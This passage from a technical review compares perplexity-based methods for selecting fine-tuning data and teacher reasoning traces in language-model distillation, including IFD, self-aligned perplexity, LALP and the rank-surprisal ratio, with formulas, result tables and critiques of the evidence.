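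| Mixed instruction data, one answer per question (Zhang and colleagues) | +2.4 to +3.9 |
| Maths answers from one teacher (Just and colleagues) | +1.5 to +3.8 |
| Six strategies on 17 tasks (Ren and colleagues) | +0.8 |
| Six strategies on planning tasks (Ren and colleagues) | +2.9 |
| Long traces from three teachers (Just and colleagues) | −1.9 and +0.5 |
| Long traces from eleven teachers (Yang and colleagues) | −0.6 to +3.2 |

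(For the single-teacher pools, the gain is the accuracy with the most probable third minus the average of the three thirds.)

Just and colleagues conclude that the score works for short answers from one teacher and fails for long traces from several. Neither length nor the number of teachers seems to be enough on its own to make it fail. Perplexity correctly ranked QwQ-32B's long answers when they were the only candidates. GRAPE's first pool contained answers from at least six models, and students trained on the answers it selected still performed well. But Zhang and colleagues had limited that test to step-by-step reasoning so that style and format would vary less.

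A better explanation is that perplexity fails when differences between teachers' habits outweigh differences between individual answers. Sixteen answers by the same teacher share its vocabulary, layout and tendency to repeat itself. These habits shift all their scores by similar amounts, so differences between the scores are more likely to reflect how well each answer suits the student. When the pool mixes answers from several teachers, differences in habits also affect the scores. Long traces make this worse because they leave more room for repetition.

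Perplexity then largely selects a teacher, and the result depends on whether the teacher with the most predictable writing is also a good one. In Just and colleagues' pool it wasn't, and the score nearly excluded the best teacher. In Yang and colleagues' pool, the most predictable teachers were mediocre but much better than the three brief ones, so the score slightly beat random choice. The Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 pool is harder to classify because its answers came from many sources and varied freely in style. Perhaps the preference winners were both better and more predictable, so choosing by source would also have helped.

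This explanation suggests choosing the teacher by other means and using perplexity only to rank that teacher's answers. The tests with thirds support the second step, although they don't show how much a developer would gain by picking the single most probable answer out of 16. None of these experiments tested the explanation directly, so the role of filler remains an inference from pools in which the teacher, the length and the reasoning all changed together. A direct test would take a pool in which perplexity works, pad a random half of the answers with restatements, and check whether the padded answers now score better and whether the student gets worse.

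## Experiments in which perplexity chose which questions to keep

A developer who uses perplexity to choose questions has to compare responses to different questions. A response may have high perplexity because the problem is hard, the student saw little text on the topic in pretraining, the answer is only a word long, or the student would have worded it differently. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have no generally accepted, rigorous definition of the difficulty that perplexity is supposed to measure.

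Suppose one question asks for the opposite of "early", and the response is "Late." The student would have written a whole sentence, so the word has a surprisal of 3.0 nats. The full stop has a surprisal of 0.2 nats. Another question is a competition problem with a 400-token solution. Forty of those tokens begin steps that are hard for the student to predict, and each has a surprisal of 3.0 nats. The other 360 have a surprisal of 0.2 nats each.

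| Response | Tokens | Total surprisal (nats) | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Late." | 2 | 3.2 | 1.60 | 4.95 |
| Competition solution | 400 | 192 | 0.48 | 1.62 |

A rule that keeps high-perplexity examples prefers "Late.", even though the solution has 40 times as many surprising tokens.

These surprisals are invented, but the question about "early" is a real training example from *InstructDiff*. *InstructDiff* briefly fine-tuned a student on a random tenth of the data and compared its scores before and after this warm-up. The surprisal of "Late." rose by 4.14 nats per token and its perplexity by 201, which implies that the perplexity went from about 3 to 205. The student had probably learned from the other examples to answer in full sentences, rather than forgotten the opposite of "early". By the same calculation, a long list of people with an interest in a new park had a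 perplexity of only about 2.6 after the warm-up.

### Dividing by the perplexity without the question

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, tried to separate the difficulty of following an instruction from the difficulty of predicting the answer text. Their instruction-following difficulty (IFD) score compares how predictable the response is with and without its question. They divided one average surprisal by the other, but later papers divide the perplexities:

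$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

A low ratio means that the question makes the response much easier for the student to predict. A ratio above 1 means that the question makes the response harder to predict, which Li and colleagues interpret as a mismatch between question and response. *Superfiltering* (2024) computes the scores with GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters, and keeps the examples with the highest ratios below 1.

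Suppose a 100-token response has a total surprisal of 120 nats without the question and 90 nats with it. The perplexities are 3.32 and 2.46, so IFD is 0.74. Dividing the surprisals instead gives 0.75. The two versions respond differently to style, however:

| Version of the response | Tokens | Nats without question | Nats with question | Ratio of perplexities | Ratio of surprisals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
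| Original | 100 | 120 | 90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Less familiar wording, 0.5 nats more per token | 100 | 170 | 140 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Padded with 100 filler tokens at 0.1 nats | 200 | 130 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The ratio of perplexities removes any part of the surprisal that is the same with and without the question, so the unfamiliar wording has no effect. But it doesn't remove the effect of padding. Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, rewrite the score token by token, which shows why:

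$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i\right)$$

Here Δ is the number of nats by which the question makes a token easier to predict. Filler has a Δ near zero, so it pulls the average towards zero and the ratio towards 1. Padding therefore makes a response look easier by perplexity but harder by IFD, so a developer who keeps responses with high IFD scores will tend to keep padded ones. In the original ratio of surprisals, length cancels out, so easily predicted filler hardly matters, but unfamiliar wording raises the score.

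The question barely affects the probability of many response tokens. Fu and colleagues scored Alpaca-GPT4, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers by GPT-4. They found that the question changed the log-probability of about 22% of response tokens by no more than 0.01 nats when GPT-2 was the scorer, and about 28% with two larger models. For example, once a response contains "famous scientist" and "Albert", "Einstein" is easy to predict whatever the question was. They also found that replacing "average" with "mean" in one instruction lowered the score sharply.

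The type of task also affects IFD. In the original Alpaca dataset, Li and colleagues found that the top 5% of scores mostly belonged to requests such as "write a story" or "explain a concept", and the bottom 5% to requests such as "rewrite the sentence". A rewriting question already contains most of the answer, which makes the response much easier to predict. Li and colleagues think high scores identify tasks that need more creativity and understanding, but the scores may just identify tasks with long, open-ended answers.

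Fu and colleagues' results fit the second explanation. They trained two students, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on 5% of Alpaca-GPT4 and averaged each student's scores on eight benchmarks. Choosing examples by IFD gave averages of 46.9 for Llama and 56.8 for Qwen, choosing the longest responses gave 46.8 and 56.9, and choosing at random gave 43.0 and 49.7. Most of IFD's lead over random choice comes from grade-school maths (GSM8K), on which Qwen scored 86.5% with IFD and 33.1% with random examples. Without that benchmark, IFD's lead shrinks from 3.9 points to 1.5 for Llama and from 7.1 to 0.5 for Qwen. Perhaps the longer answers mainly kept the students writing out their working.

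### Low, middle and high perplexity under equal budgets

Of four studies from 2026, only *InstructDiff*, from January, compares all three levels of perplexity on questions and answers. For each of four domains, the researchers took 10,000 examples and kept a tenth of them, or a fifth for code. The student was Qwen2.5-7B for maths and Llama-3-8B for the rest. These are average benchmark scores:

| Examples kept | Maths | General instructions | Medicine | Code |
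|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 27.0 | 5.7 | 49.8 | 40.3 |
| Middle perplexity | 25.6 | 4.9 | 42.4 | 41.3 |
| Highest perplexity | 22.8 | 5.6 | 50.5 | 39.7 |
| Random | 25.8 | 3.8 | 46.8 | 40.8 |
| Highest IFD | 22.0 | 6.5 | 44.6 | 37.1 |
| Longest responses | 18.8 | 7.0 | 38.8 | 43.0 |
| All 10,000 | 27.1 | 4.9 | 53.1 | 43.0 |

Of the three perplexity bands, low perplexity did best overall. It beat random choice by one to three points in three domains and trailed by half a point in code. High perplexity did about as well in medicine and general instructions but lost three points in maths. Oddly, both extremes beat random choice in medicine, while the middle band did much worse. The student had scored 47.9 before any medical training, so training on the middle band or the random sample lowered its score. If each figure comes from a single training run, as seems likely, some of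 this pattern may be noise.

Choosing by IFD beat random choice only on general instructions, the kind of data Li and colleagues designed it for. Choosing the longest responses did even better on general instructions, but gave the worst result of all in maths.

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, April 2026) tested IFD but not plain perplexity. Han and Huang used IFD to select a tenth of Alpaca-GPT4 and a tenth of WizardLM, a dataset whose instructions a model had rewritten to be harder. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on each selection, and a judge model compared these students' answers with those of students trained on the full dataset. In all four settings, the IFD students won more often than they lost, and the difference was 19% to 29% of the questions.

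These wins may partly reflect longer answers, since the judge was told to consider the level of detail. On AlpacaEval, the IFD students trained on WizardLM had higher raw win rates than the full-data students, but lower ones after correction for length. They also did worse on IFEval, which automatically checks whether an answer meets requirements such as a word limit. On Alpaca-GPT4, both students lost about 6.5 points. Han and Huang included a random baseline only in a separate medical test of their own method, with 30% of the data kept, so their study can't show whether IFD is better than random selection.

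They also asked whether difficult examples are good teaching examples. They placed each candidate in the prompt before related questions and measured how much it lowered those questions' IFD. On Alpaca-GPT4, the top tenth by this measure and the top tenth by IFD shared 10% of their examples, the overlap expected by chance. On WizardLM, they shared 14%. Over the full datasets, the two measures had correlations of 0.39 and 0.26, although the paper's abstract describes the relation as negative.

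*PPL-Factory*, from July, compares middle and high perplexity with random choice on GSM8K and MATH. The students were instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers kept 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples. Averaged over the three budgets, the accuracies were:

| Task and student | Random | Middle perplexity | High perplexity | PPL-Factory's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
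| GSM8K, 1B | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.0% | 37.6% |
| GSM8K, 3B | 61.6% | 61.3% | 60.1% | 62.4% |
| GSM8K, 8B | 66.8% | 65.3% | 60.7% | 68.7% |
| MATH, 1B | 20.2% | 18.9% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| MATH, 3B | 27.5% | 25.3% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| MATH, 8B | 35.1% | 32.7% | 33.5% | 35.3% |

The plain middle band scored lower than random choice in every row. High perplexity beat random choice only with the two smaller students on MATH, by about a point or less. All 39 MATH scores in the paper are multiples of 0.2, as a single run on 500 problems would produce, although the researchers describe them as averages over several runs. The sampling error of one such score is about two points.

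PPL-Factory's own rule also favours middling perplexity, but it draws at random from a wider band and scores the reasoning and the final answer separately. It beat random choice in 17 of the 18 combinations of student, task and budget, by 1.4 points on average. Scoring the two parts separately seems to matter more than the band. When the researchers scored the whole response at once for the 1B student on GSM8K, accuracy averaged 36.0%, no better than with random choice. This may be another case of dilution, because the final answer is only a few tokens long.

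In November, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested high perplexity and four other measures of difficulty. They trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three multiple-choice datasets about everyday situations and kept between 1% and 75% of the examples. No measure reliably beat random choice, which was often the best method. They then trained OLMo 2 on parts of a 50,000-example sample of Tulu 3, the mixed instruction data that also supplied part of GRAPE's pool. The tests were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), BBH (reasoning puzzles) and HumanEval (short programs):

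| Share kept | Rule | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | High perplexity | 61.6% | 11.5% | 6.5% |
| 1% | Random | 60.9% | 47.4% | 30.8% |
| 10% | High perplexity | 61.6% | 48.7% | 33.1% |
| 10% | Random | 61.6% | 48.5% | 31.1% |
| 25% | High perplexity | 61.7% | 48.3% | 31.4% |
| 25% | Random | 61.7% | 48.2% | 37.5% |

Training on 500 high-perplexity examples (1%) severely hurt the student's performance on the two tests that require it to write out reasoning or code, but not on the one that requires only a letter. This would be expected if many of the 500 responses were as short as "Late." and taught the student to answer without writing out any steps.

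### Why the preferred direction changes

Perplexity picks out different things in different datasets. The highest-scoring examples may be errors in a set with many faulty solutions, but hard problems in a clean set. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) models a selector that imperfectly judges both the difficulty and the correctness of examples. The theory predicts that whether keeping a subset helps depends on the amount and quality of the data. The paper offers this as an explanation for the contradictory advice on choosing maths data. Its experiments used images, so it is less certain that the findings apply to language models.

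The amount of data also matters in a theory from *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026). In its simplified model, keeping hard examples is best when there are many examples relative to the number of input dimensions, and keeping easy ones is best when there are few. Intuitively, a student with little data still has to learn the main pattern, which typical examples show most clearly, while one with plenty of data has already learned it and gains more from the exceptions.

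This doesn't translate directly into a rule about how much of a dataset to keep. In training on Wikipedia text, *PPL-Factory* found that low perplexity worked best when 60% to 90% of the text was kept. At 30% or less, it favors a random draw from the middle of the perplexity range. The theory concerns the size of the pool, not the share kept from it, so these results don't necessarily contradict it, though they appear to reverse it. The paper's explanation is that keeping most of the text only requires excluding the strangest examples, whereas when little is kept, the easiest text is too repetitive to teach much.

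The effect of selecting by perplexity depends on the student model, because the same example can be easy for one model and hard for another. In PPL-Factory, choosing high-perplexity examples hurt the 8B student, the strongest one, most on both tasks. On GSM8K, it scored 6.2 points lower than with random choice. This is surprising, since the strongest student might be expected to benefit most from hard examples. Perhaps most of the reasoning is easy for a strong student, so the examples with the highest perplexity are those with odd formatting or mistakes.

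The selected data can also vary greatly with the student model. *InstructDiff* proposes an entropy-based rule in place of perplexity. Applied to the same pool, the rule selected sets of examples that overlapped by more than 60% for two sizes of Qwen2.5, but by only 15% to 20% between Qwen and Llama models. Random selection would give an overlap of about 10%.

None of the four studies deliberately held response style constant, so style could partly explain any of these differences. InstructDiff includes rules based on length, but doesn't compare perplexity levels among responses of similar length. Han and Huang's length correction applies to the students' answers in the test, not to the training responses. The multiple-choice datasets in Pandia and colleagues' study come closest to a control, because all the responses have nearly the same form, with no room for padding. High perplexity there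 should mostly mean that the student doesn't expect the right option, yet choosing high-perplexity questions still gave no reliable advantage over choosing questions at random. So style can't be the only reason perplexity fails to find the most useful questions.

### Coverage of the data

Pandia and colleagues suggest that difficulty scores fail because they select examples from too narrow a part of the dataset. They represented each example by the student's internal state after processing it, grouped similar examples into clusters, and compared each cluster's share of the selected subset with its share of the full dataset. Random subsets always matched the full dataset best. The student's accuracy tended to fall as the mismatch grew, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90.

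Those correlations probably overstate the importance of coverage because they combine subsets of different sizes. A subset with 75% of the data resembles the full dataset almost automatically, and it also gives the student more to learn from. Correlations calculated separately for each size would be more informative.

Selecting for coverage directly is a better test. Pandia and colleagues did this by dividing the data into as many clusters as the number of examples they wanted, then picking one example at random from each. On the multiple-choice datasets, this did about as well as random choice, because those datasets are uniform and a random sample already covers them well. It helped more on Tulu 3, where a small random sample can easily miss a rare type of task. Averaged over subsets of 5% to 25% of the data, it beat random choice by 0.9 points on MMLU, 0.2 on BBH and 1.3 on HumanEval.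 The HumanEval average is uncertain because the method scored 4.7 points below random choice with 5% of the data and 2.7 above it with 25%.

If coverage matters, comparing a perplexity rule with random choice measures two effects at once. The rule may select more useful examples, but it also reduces variety by taking them all from one part of the perplexity range. It could therefore do worse than random choice even if perplexity is related to usefulness. Pandia and colleagues checked this by taking the highest-perplexity example from each cluster instead of a random one, which keeps the variety. Accuracy did not improve, and with small budgets it sometimes fell. They didn't try the lowest-perplexity example from each cluster, which InstructDiff's results suggest would have been better.

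## Three replacement scores, their results and their weak points

Researchers have proposed three scores to replace plain perplexity. Self-aligned perplexity keeps the formula but first shows the student examples of its own writing. LALP removes most of the earlier text and averages over reasoning steps instead of tokens. The rank-surprisal ratio (RSR) adds a second measurement, each token's rank among the student's predictions. Each score beat plain perplexity in the paper that introduced it, but the three papers used different students, teachers and response lengths, and none tested all three scores on the same data.

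### Self-aligned perplexity

Ren and colleagues start from the idea that a model is most familiar with text it wrote itself. Their algorithm chooses one generation strategy from several:

1. Have each strategy answer the same 50 training questions.
2. Have the student answer them too, and keep the answers that the task's grading script accepts.
3. For each of a strategy's answers, draw two of the student's correct answers to other questions and put them in the prompt as examples of style.
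4. Compute the perplexity of the strategy's answer after this prompt.
5. Average over the questions and choose the strategy with the lowest average.

The examples come from other questions so that the student can't copy the solution from them. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two examples, the score of a response of *n* tokens is

$$\text{SPPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(y_i \mid e_1, e_2, x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

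An earlier version by Ren and colleagues used a single example, with an instruction to follow its style strictly. Compared with plain perplexity, the score also requires 50 answers by the student and a longer prompt in every scoring pass.

These are the students' average accuracies after training on the strategy that each score chose:

| Tasks | Plain perplexity | Self-aligned perplexity | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|
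| 17 main tasks | 63.83% | 64.16% | 62.91% |
| 6 planning tasks (PlanBench) | 42.54% | 45.00% | 46.93% |

Self-aligned perplexity's lead of 0.33 points over plain perplexity on the main tasks comes from ten of the 51 combinations of student and task. In those ten, the strategies' accuracies had a standard deviation above 4 points, and self-aligned perplexity did 1.76 points better. The two scores were about level on the other 41. Most of the lead also comes from one student, Mistral, which gained 0.86 points on average, while Qwen2.5 gained 0.12 and Llama 3 gained nothing.

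A score that helps only when the choice matters is still useful, but a developer can't identify those ten combinations in advance, because the standard deviation is calculated from students that have already been trained. Ren and colleagues found that, as a rough guide, strategies tend to differ on tasks where going from 100 to 1,000 training examples raises accuracy by more than about 2%, but checking this also requires training runs.

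Self-aligned perplexity ranks the full set of strategies barely better than plain perplexity does. Its weighted Spearman correlation with accuracy was 0.324, compared with 0.301 for plain perplexity. The 0.324 is an average over three samples of 50 questions, which gave 0.317, 0.288 and 0.367, so the correlation varied more between samples than it improved over plain perplexity. Short trial runs, with training on 100 examples from each strategy at a high learning rate, ranked the strategies better, with a correlation of 0.409. However, the strategies that came first in those trials led to slightly lower accuracy (63.8%).

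On PlanBench, self-aligned perplexity had a larger advantage over plain perplexity, 2.46 points, and all three students benefited. IFD, which divides a response's perplexity by its perplexity without the question, did better still, but only because of Mistral, for which it reached 52.88%, the same score as making the best choice on every task. For the other two students, self-aligned perplexity beat IFD by 0.3 and 1.5 points. On the main tasks, IFD did no better than picking a strategy at random. Neither score is clearly safer for a new kind of task, and always using Claude's answers beat self-aligned perplexity on PlanBench by 1.4 points.

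Removing the correctness check in step 2 hardly changed results on the main tasks but made results on PlanBench worse. With the check, however, the score only works if the student can already solve some of the questions. Ren and colleagues left out PlanBench's plan-execution task because Qwen2.5 never solved it.

### Style examples that the student did not write

To show how the score works, Ren and colleagues returned to the commonsense answers on which plain perplexity had favoured step-by-step and redundant writing. They put one example in the prompt and scored Mistral's perplexity on all three styles again. On ECQA, the results were:

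| Style of answer | No example | Step-by-step example | Direct example | Redundant example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 4.48 | 3.70 | 4.85 | 4.33 |
| Direct (GPT-4o) | 5.55 | 4.12 | 4.77 | 4.46 |
| Redundant | 4.94 | 4.33 | 5.62 | 4.33 |

A direct example makes direct answers easier for the student to predict and the other two styles harder. The matching style has the lowest perplexity in each column, and also on PIQA. In three of the six cases, however, its perplexity is less than 0.01 below that of step-by-step answers, so the example sometimes only cancels the advantage of writing in steps.

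Ren and colleagues describe this as the effect of the student's own prediction, but the examples in the prompt came from GPT-4o and from the other prompted styles. The table therefore shows that perplexity follows the style of those examples. It doesn't show which style Mistral uses on these questions, so its own answers might have moved the score towards the direct answers or further towards the step-by-step ones. There was also no correct ranking of these two styles for the score to recover, because step-by-step and direct answers had trained Mistral about equally well.

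The earlier version has better evidence, but only from three hand-picked pairs, on GSM8K, MATH algebra and API-Bank, in which the answers with lower ordinary perplexity trained the worse student. When scored after the student's own answers, GPT-4o's step-by-step solutions had lower perplexity than Claude's direct ones on GSM8K (2.26 against 2.45) and MATH algebra (1.91 against 2.02), while Claude's answers had lower perplexity on API-Bank (2.90 against 2.98). In all three pairs, this score gives lower perplexity to the answers that trained the more accurate student.

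### LALP: scoring one step at a time

Just and colleagues designed local average log-probability for long reasoning traces. A separate language model, GLM-4.5-Air, first splits the trace into logical steps without changing its wording. (They had tried splitting it by sentence.) The student then scores each step while seeing only the question, the *k* steps before it and the earlier tokens of the step itself. For a step *s*ⱼ with |*s*ⱼ| tokens, the score is the average log-probability

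$$\ell_j = \frac{1}{|s_j|}\sum_{t=1}^{|s_j|} \ln p(s_{j,t} \mid x, s_{j-k}, \dots, s_{j-1}, s_{j,1}, \dots, s_{j,t-1})$$

and the score of a trace with *J* steps is the plain average of its step scores:

$$\text{LALP} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \ell_j$$

The developer keeps the trace with the highest LALP. A five-word step counts as much as a page of algebra.

The case for local context rests partly on a measurement of similarity. Just and colleagues converted solutions to AIME 2025 problems into vectors and looked for the closest match in the training data. Whole solutions had an average similarity of 0.76 to their nearest neighbour, and single steps had 0.935. They conclude that students learn reusable steps and recombine them. That is plausible, but some of the difference arises because single steps have more candidates to match. A trace has perhaps 100 to 300 steps, so each test step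 is compared with 100 to 300 times as many candidates as a whole solution is. A generic step such as "Substituting *x* = 2 gives" would also have a close match in almost any collection of maths.

LALP takes much more compute than perplexity. A trace of 200 steps needs 200 forward passes instead of one, although each pass is short and a developer can run many at once. Splitting the trace into steps probably takes more compute than scoring it, because GLM-4.5-Air has to write out the whole trace again, often more than 10,000 tokens. 200 questions were enough to reproduce the teacher ranking from all 817.

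The main test used the pool of correct traces from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B in which plain perplexity did about as well as random choice. With one trace per question, the averages over seven maths benchmarks were:

| Student | Lowest LALP | Highest LALP | QwQ-32B's traces only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.9% | 44.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.3% | 72.6% | 71.9% |

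LALP beat random choice by 3.3 points for the smaller student and 7.5 for the larger. It also narrowly beat the best single teacher, though a developer would not have known in advance which teacher was best.

Much of the gain comes from small benchmarks. For the larger student, half of the lead over random choice comes from eight more correct answers on the 30 questions of AIME 2025. If all 1,746 test questions counted equally, the lead would be 2.8 points for the larger student and 1.0 for the smaller. Luck in sampling answers does not explain the AIME result. When Just and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly, the student trained on responses selected with LALP averaged 66.2% on AIME, and the one trained on responses selected with perplexity averaged 44.2%. But each figure seems to come from a single trained model, so variation between training runs could still explain the difference.

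A better mix of teachers explains little of LALP's gain. When traces were selected by LALP, 36% to 45% came from QwQ-32B, the best teacher, compared with 7% to 9% when they were selected by perplexity. But if a mixture gave the weighted average of its teachers' results, LALP's shares would beat equal shares by less than one point for either student. So either selecting by LALP picked out better traces within each teacher's output, or the gain was partly due to chance.

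LALP also beat perplexity in other subjects. The larger student scored 70.2% on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, after training on maths traces chosen by LALP, and 61.1% after training on those chosen by perplexity. In a separate experiment with programming data, LALP led by 2.9 to 4.5 points at each level of difficulty. Neither comparison includes a random draw, which had beaten perplexity for this student in maths, so some of these leads may reflect a weak baseline.

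For the window test, Just and colleagues gave the student 5%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the preceding steps as context. With 5% or 25%, LALP ranked the three teachers in the same order as the accuracies they produced. With 50% or more, the ranking moved towards the plain perplexity ranking, eventually putting Qwen3-32B, the worst teacher, first. The steps had equal weight throughout, so the shorter context must have changed the ranking. However, a 25% window is not always very local, since it can cover 50 steps near the end of a 200-step trace.

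Just and colleagues acknowledge that LALP can't check consistency over long distances. If an early step is wrong, later steps that follow correctly from it can still score well.

### RSR: unlikely words that rank high

Yang and colleagues want traces that the student would rarely write but can still follow. They look for tokens that have a low probability but still rank near the top of the student's predictions. A token's rank is 1 plus the number of tokens the student gives a higher probability. If the student's first choice has a probability of 0.4 and its second choice 0.2, the second has rank 2 and a surprisal of 1.6 nats.

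The simplest way to combine the two is to divide each token's rank *r* by its surprisal *s* and average the results. This fails on real text. A token that the student predicts with near certainty has a surprisal close to zero, so its ratio is enormous, and a few such tokens pushed the average for whole datasets above 10 million. Yang and colleagues therefore weight each token's ratio by its surprisal, and the troublesome division cancels:

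$$\frac{\sum_i s_i \,(r_i / s_i)}{\sum_i s_i} = \frac{\sum_i r_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Very high ranks cause a second problem. In one trace by GPT-OSS-20B, the word "trick" had rank 1,414 and a surprisal of 10.69 nats. A handful of such words could dominate the sum, although a student can hardly tell rank 1,000 from rank 2,000. The final score therefore counts every rank above 100 as 100:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_i \min(r_i, 100)}{\sum_i s_i}$$

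Lower is meant to be better. The results for Qwen-2.5-7B show what the ratio adds:

| Teacher | Average clipped rank | Average surprisal (nats) | RSR | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 2.28 | 0.82 | 2.78 | 52.0% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 1.87 | 0.65 | 2.89 | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.48 | 0.83 | 3.00 | 47.8% |
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 2.42 | 0.80 | 3.02 | 45.0% |
| Magistral-Small | 1.71 | 0.55 | 3.09 | 47.6% |
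| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.19 | 1.36 | 3.83 | 42.7% |

Magistral-Small's traces have a poor ratio because their surprisal is very low, and GPT-OSS-20B's because their ranks are very high. The ratio can therefore favor traces between these extremes, which perplexity can't. It also separates QwQ-32B from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3-235B-Thinking, although the three teachers' traces have nearly the same surprisal.

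Yang and colleagues support the idea with a simulation. They gave an artificial student a vocabulary of 50 tokens and two writing patterns, one supplying 80% of its predictions and the other 20%. The average ratio was 1.30 for text from the rarer pattern, 1.69 for text from the main pattern and 2.23 for text from an unrelated pattern. The simulation includes no training, so it shows only that the ratio is lowest for the kind of text they had assumed to be useful. They say they know of no deeper theory behind the formula.

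The main evidence for RSR is its correlation with accuracy across the eleven teachers. This averaged 0.86 over the five students, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with an average of 0.49 for plain surprisal. When the three brief teachers are removed, surprisal's average correlation changes sign, but RSR's, recalculated from the published scores, is still 0.74, ranging from 0.62 to 0.88. RSR can therefore rank teachers that all write at length.

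Variations on the formula weaken the case somewhat. These are the average correlations:

| Version of the score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ranks clipped at 100 | 0.86 |
| Clipped at 500 | 0.82 |
| Clipped at 50 | 0.70 |
| No clipping | 0.70 |
| Clipped rank alone | 0.55 |
| Rank minus surprisal | 0.59 |
| Qwen-3-14B's scores used for all five students | 0.79 |

Halving the limit from 100 to 50 weakens RSR's predictions as much as removing the limit does. The same eleven teachers supplied the test results, so 100 may suit these data unusually well. In the last row, one student's scores predicted the other students' results almost as well as those students' own scores did, so RSR mostly measures which teachers are good for students in general.

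RSR did well at choosing traces too. From 33 traces per problem, it took the one with the lowest ratio, and the students averaged 51.3%, against 44.0% for random choice and 45.1% for lowest surprisal. The table compares it with stronger alternatives:

| Student | Best by a judge model | Lowest RSR | QwQ-32B only | One trace from every teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 73.4% | 78.6% | 77.4% | 72.7% |
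| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 25.6% | 28.5% | 27.1% | 41.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51.8% | 53.2% | 52.0% | 54.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 61.2% | 58.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 32.8% | 34.8% | 33.0% | 35.3% |

RSR beat the judge model in all five comparisons, using about a twelfth of the computation. The traces it selected also beat QwQ-32B's for all five students, but by only 1.2 points on average. Between 45% and 77% of the selected traces were QwQ-32B's, so most of the gain over random choice came from selecting a good teacher, and less from finding the best trace for each problem. Giving RSR one trace per teacher to choose from instead of three lowered the average by only 0.8 points, which supports the same conclusion.

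The last column shows results from training on all the problems with eleven traces each, which gives 55,000 examples instead of 5,000. Selection produced better results than this larger set for two students and worse results for three, with a wide gap for LLaMA-3.1-8B. A developer with enough computing power may get better results by training such a student on the full set.

With a pool of seven teachers that excluded QwQ-32B, RSR still beat random choice, by 4.0 points for Qwen-3-14B and 2.7 for Qwen-2.5-7B, but it did slightly worse than the best single teacher in that pool. When Yang and colleagues used RSR to choose one of six teachers, based on 200 traces from each, the result was Qwen-3-30B-Thinking for every student. That choice gave an average accuracy of 48.8%, close to the best possible 49.4%, but the score did not match different teachers to different students.

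RSR needs one forward pass per trace. Scoring 5,000 traces with a student of 7 or 8 billion parameters took about an hour on one H200 GPU. Scoring the full pool of 165,000 would take about 33 GPU-hours, compared with 56 for one training run of the 7-billion-parameter student.

### Two results on local scoring that do not agree

Yang and colleagues also tested a score based on local context and found it little better than plain perplexity. Its correlation with accuracy averaged 0.51, against 0.49 for ordinary surprisal, and ranged from 0.31 for Qwen-3-14B to 0.72 for Qwen-2.5-3B. For Qwen-2.5-7B, they report both scores for six teachers, and the teachers rank in the same order on both. But in Just and colleagues' experiments, shortening the context corrected a wrong ranking.

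The two groups tested different scores. Yang and colleagues gave the student several preceding sentences and averaged over tokens, without splitting traces into logical steps or giving the steps equal weight. Long or wordy steps therefore still count for more than short ones.

The two groups may also calculate their scores differently. In Yang and colleagues' data, average surprisal rises when the student can't see the earlier text, for example from 0.65 to 1.16 nats for Qwen-3-8B's traces. This is expected, because the student has less to go on. Just and colleagues' LALP values move in the opposite direction and stay under 0.3 nats for the smaller student. But in their own window test, the same student's scores lie between about 0.7 and 1.3 nats, which fits Yang and colleagues' figures. The much lower values must reflect either an additional step in the calculation or a very strong effect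 of equal weighting. Until someone explains them, it is hard to say which calculation produced the good results.

The two studies also used different student models and traces. Just and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on 817 problems, using only traces with correct answers. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned base models on 5,000 problems and included traces with wrong answers. The only teachers both studies used were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and they probably used different versions of DeepSeek-R1.

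The larger study deserves more weight for ranking teachers. A random score would put three teachers in the right order one time in six, and the second student adds little evidence because it learned from the same three. A random score would almost never put eleven teachers in nearly the right order, and local surprisal failed that harder test. The two studies do not conflict on choosing individual traces, because Yang and colleagues did not use local surprisal for that. They have released all 33 of their datasets, so anyone could run the full LALP procedure on them.

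### Scoring only the steps after a mistake

Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, also use local scoring, but they score only the part of a solution where the student has to depart from its own mistake. They call a trace "reachable" if the student would have a fair chance of writing it.

For each maths question, the student makes five attempts. If at least one fails, a teacher (DeepSeek-V3.2) receives a failed attempt and writes five corrections. Each correction keeps the student's work up to the first error and continues from there to the right answer. The teacher's instructions depend on the student's results. If the student keeps giving the same wrong answer, the teacher addresses that misconception in several different ways. If the wrong answers vary, the teacher supplies a clear framework, and if the student usually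 succeeds, the teacher changes as little as possible.

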